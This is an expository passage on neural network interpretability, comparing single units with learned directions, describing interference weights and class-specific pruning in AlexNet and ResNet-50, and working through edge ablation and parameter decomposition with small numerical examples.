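Units still match recognisable concepts better than arbitrary directions do. In addition to the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, *Network Dissection* (2017) found fewer recognisable concepts in AlexNet's conv5 as random rotations moved its axes further from the units. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) cites this alongside other work in which a single concept involved several units and a single unit contributed to several concepts. The two findings are compatible, since a direction can be weighted heavily towards a few units without coinciding with any of them.

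Colin and colleagues measured how strongly their learned directions leaned towards single units. For a direction d in a layer of p units, the score is

alignment = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A direction that consists of one unit scores 1, and a direction with equal weights on all units scores 0. The average was 0.45 in VGG-16 and 0.40 in ResNet-50.

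In a layer of 512 units, a direction with equal weights on 166 of them would score 0.45, and one with equal weights on 195 would score 0.40. Real directions have unequal weights, so a few units may dominate, but the directions are clearly far from single units. They are also more concentrated than chance would suggest, since 512 positive weights drawn at random from half of a normal distribution would score about 0.21.

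The factorisation may make features look more spread out than they are. It uses only ten patterns to describe a layer's activity on 300 images, so each pattern may blend several features. But if each feature were stored in a single unit, each pattern would have to blend a great many features.

Studying units alone can also mislead when comparing networks. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were about equally easy to understand when measured by single units, but ResNet-50 was easier when measured by directions. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet-50, which its lower alignment score suggests. Comparing node knockout between two networks could mislead in the same way, because a difference in damage might reflect how closely their features align with units.

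### What a single connection means

Connections are easy to interpret when the units at both ends each have one meaning. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues examined the weights from a unit that detects short curves to a unit in a later layer that detects longer ones. The positive weights form the shape of the longer curve, so the later unit activates more strongly when there are pieces of curve along that shape. The weights are negative for curves in the opposite orientation.

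If two connected units are both polysemantic, the single weight between them links every meaning of one to every meaning of the other. Olah and colleagues give the example of two units with five meanings each, whose connection is in effect 25 connections that can't be considered separately. Deleting the weight removes all 25 at once, including any that hurt the network's performance.

Some of those combinations may serve no function. In the triangle, the combined weight from feature 1 to the readout of feature 2 is d₁ · d₂ = −½. The two features are unrelated, and the weight is there only because their directions overlap. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a whole model from its weights, as opposed to explaining its behaviour on one example.

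### Choosing connections by what they do for one class

Synapse knockout deletes weights at random and pruning keeps those that matter for overall accuracy. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, asked which of AlexNet's weights each single class needs. For each of the 1,000 output units, they proceeded as follows:

1. Estimate how much every weight contributes to that output unit on images of the class, by multiplying the activity passing through the weight by the output's sensitivity to it.
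2. Set weights to zero, starting with the lowest scores, first in the dense layers and then in the convolutional ones. Adjust the output unit's bias to correct for any overall shift.
3. Stop when accuracy on the class falls below a chosen threshold.

They then tested the pruned network on new images, using its output only for the chosen class and the intact network's outputs for the other 999. Average accuracy fell from 52.3% before pruning to 47.5%. Average sparsity was 45.3%, apparently meaning the share of weights removed.

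Andrade and Konkle call these networks surprisingly sparse, but a 45.3% reduction still leaves more than half of AlexNet's weights in use for recognising one class. About 7% of the weights lead only to other classes' output units, so if the figure includes them, a small part of the reduction was inevitable. The scores also ignore interactions between weights, so a better selection might achieve the same accuracy with far fewer. The result is therefore only an upper limit on how many weights a class needs.

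The overlap between the weights that different classes use matters more for the question of storage. Andrade and Konkle divided the number of weights that two classes share by the number that at least one of them uses. Two random selections of 54.7% of the weights would score about 0.38 on this measure. Some pairs of classes used largely separate weights, but most used very similar ones. Andrade and Konkle describe the code as semi-modular, which seems fair, since a few classes have something like their own connections while most depend on a shared network.

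In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) also select parts by their effect on the answer, but remove units. For each of 50,000 ImageNet images, they estimated how much every unit in a layer of ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the network's top answer. These contributions were concentrated in fewer units than the activations, and increasingly so in higher layers. Many units are therefore active on an image but have little effect on the top answer's score.

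They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of units that tend to influence the answer together. The groups matched classes better than single units did, although the autoencoder was trained without class labels. For the black widow spider, removing the 2% of units with the most weight in the two best-matching groups greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on other classes. Keeping only the selected units left a network that could recognise black widows and little else. Eliminating a class took fewer removals with groups based on contributions than with groups based on activations.

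This agrees with what Bau and colleagues found by ranking units one at a time. A single unit can also both help and hinder an answer. In the lower layers of ResNet-50, units that strongly raised the score at some positions in the image also tended to lower it strongly at others. Silencing such a unit removes both effects, which partly cancel, so the measured damage reflects only the difference between them.

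### Removing routes between parts

The same cancellation occurs on a larger scale in studies of circuits in language models. There, a node is usually an attention head or a dense layer, and an edge is the route by which one node's output reaches a later node. An edge is much larger than a single weight. To remove an edge, a researcher changes the later node's input so that it lacks the earlier node's output or contains that node's output on a different prompt. All other nodes still receive the original output.

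Suppose head A outputs 4. Node B adds this to the score of the right answer, and node C subtracts it. Removing A leaves the score unchanged, so A appears to do nothing. Removing only the route from A to B lowers the score by 4, while removing only the route from A to C raises it by 4. In the sentence about Mary and John, the score could be the model's preference for "John" over "Mary".

Removing a node is the same as removing all its outgoing connections at once, so removing the connections separately can show that one node serves several functions. This method can't separate two features that share a connection. To do that, a researcher would have to remove a direction from the vector the connection carries.

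### Networks with few weights

Researchers can also change the network so that its parts are easier to interpret. One way is to keep nearly all the weights at zero during training. They can then look for the smallest set of units and connections that still does a given task, and remove everything else. The idea is that a unit with very few connections has less chance to take part in many features, so training should favour units with one meaning.

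Node knockout passes on ten times as much noise as synapse knockout when a unit pools 100 equal contributions, but only twice as much when it pools four. So if training with few weights produces a more localised code, it should also narrow the gap between the knockouts. If the gap measured how far each unit stores a feature of its own, we would expect it to widen instead.

### Splitting the weights into components

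Parameter decomposition leaves the network unchanged and divides its weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component can involve many weights. There are endless ways to split the weights, so the method looks for a split in which, for each input, the network gives the same answer when all but a few components are removed.

Take a layer with two inputs and two units, and ignore the biases and the rectifier. Unit 1 has weights of 3 and 1, and unit 2 has weights of 1 and 3. These weights are the sum of two components:

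| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Component A | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Component B | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

If both inputs are 1, both units output 4, and component A produces the entire output. If the inputs are 1 and −1, the units output 2 and −2, and component B produces the entire output. Removing component A therefore eliminates the response to the first pair of inputs and leaves the response to the second pair unchanged.

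Neither knockout can remove one component without damaging the other. Silencing unit 1 changes the two responses to 0, 4 and 0, −2. Deleting only the weight of 3 leading into unit 1 changes them to 1, 4 and −1, −2. Both knockouts damage both responses because each component uses both units and all four connections. Either component can still be removed without affecting the other if each weight is split correctly between the two components.
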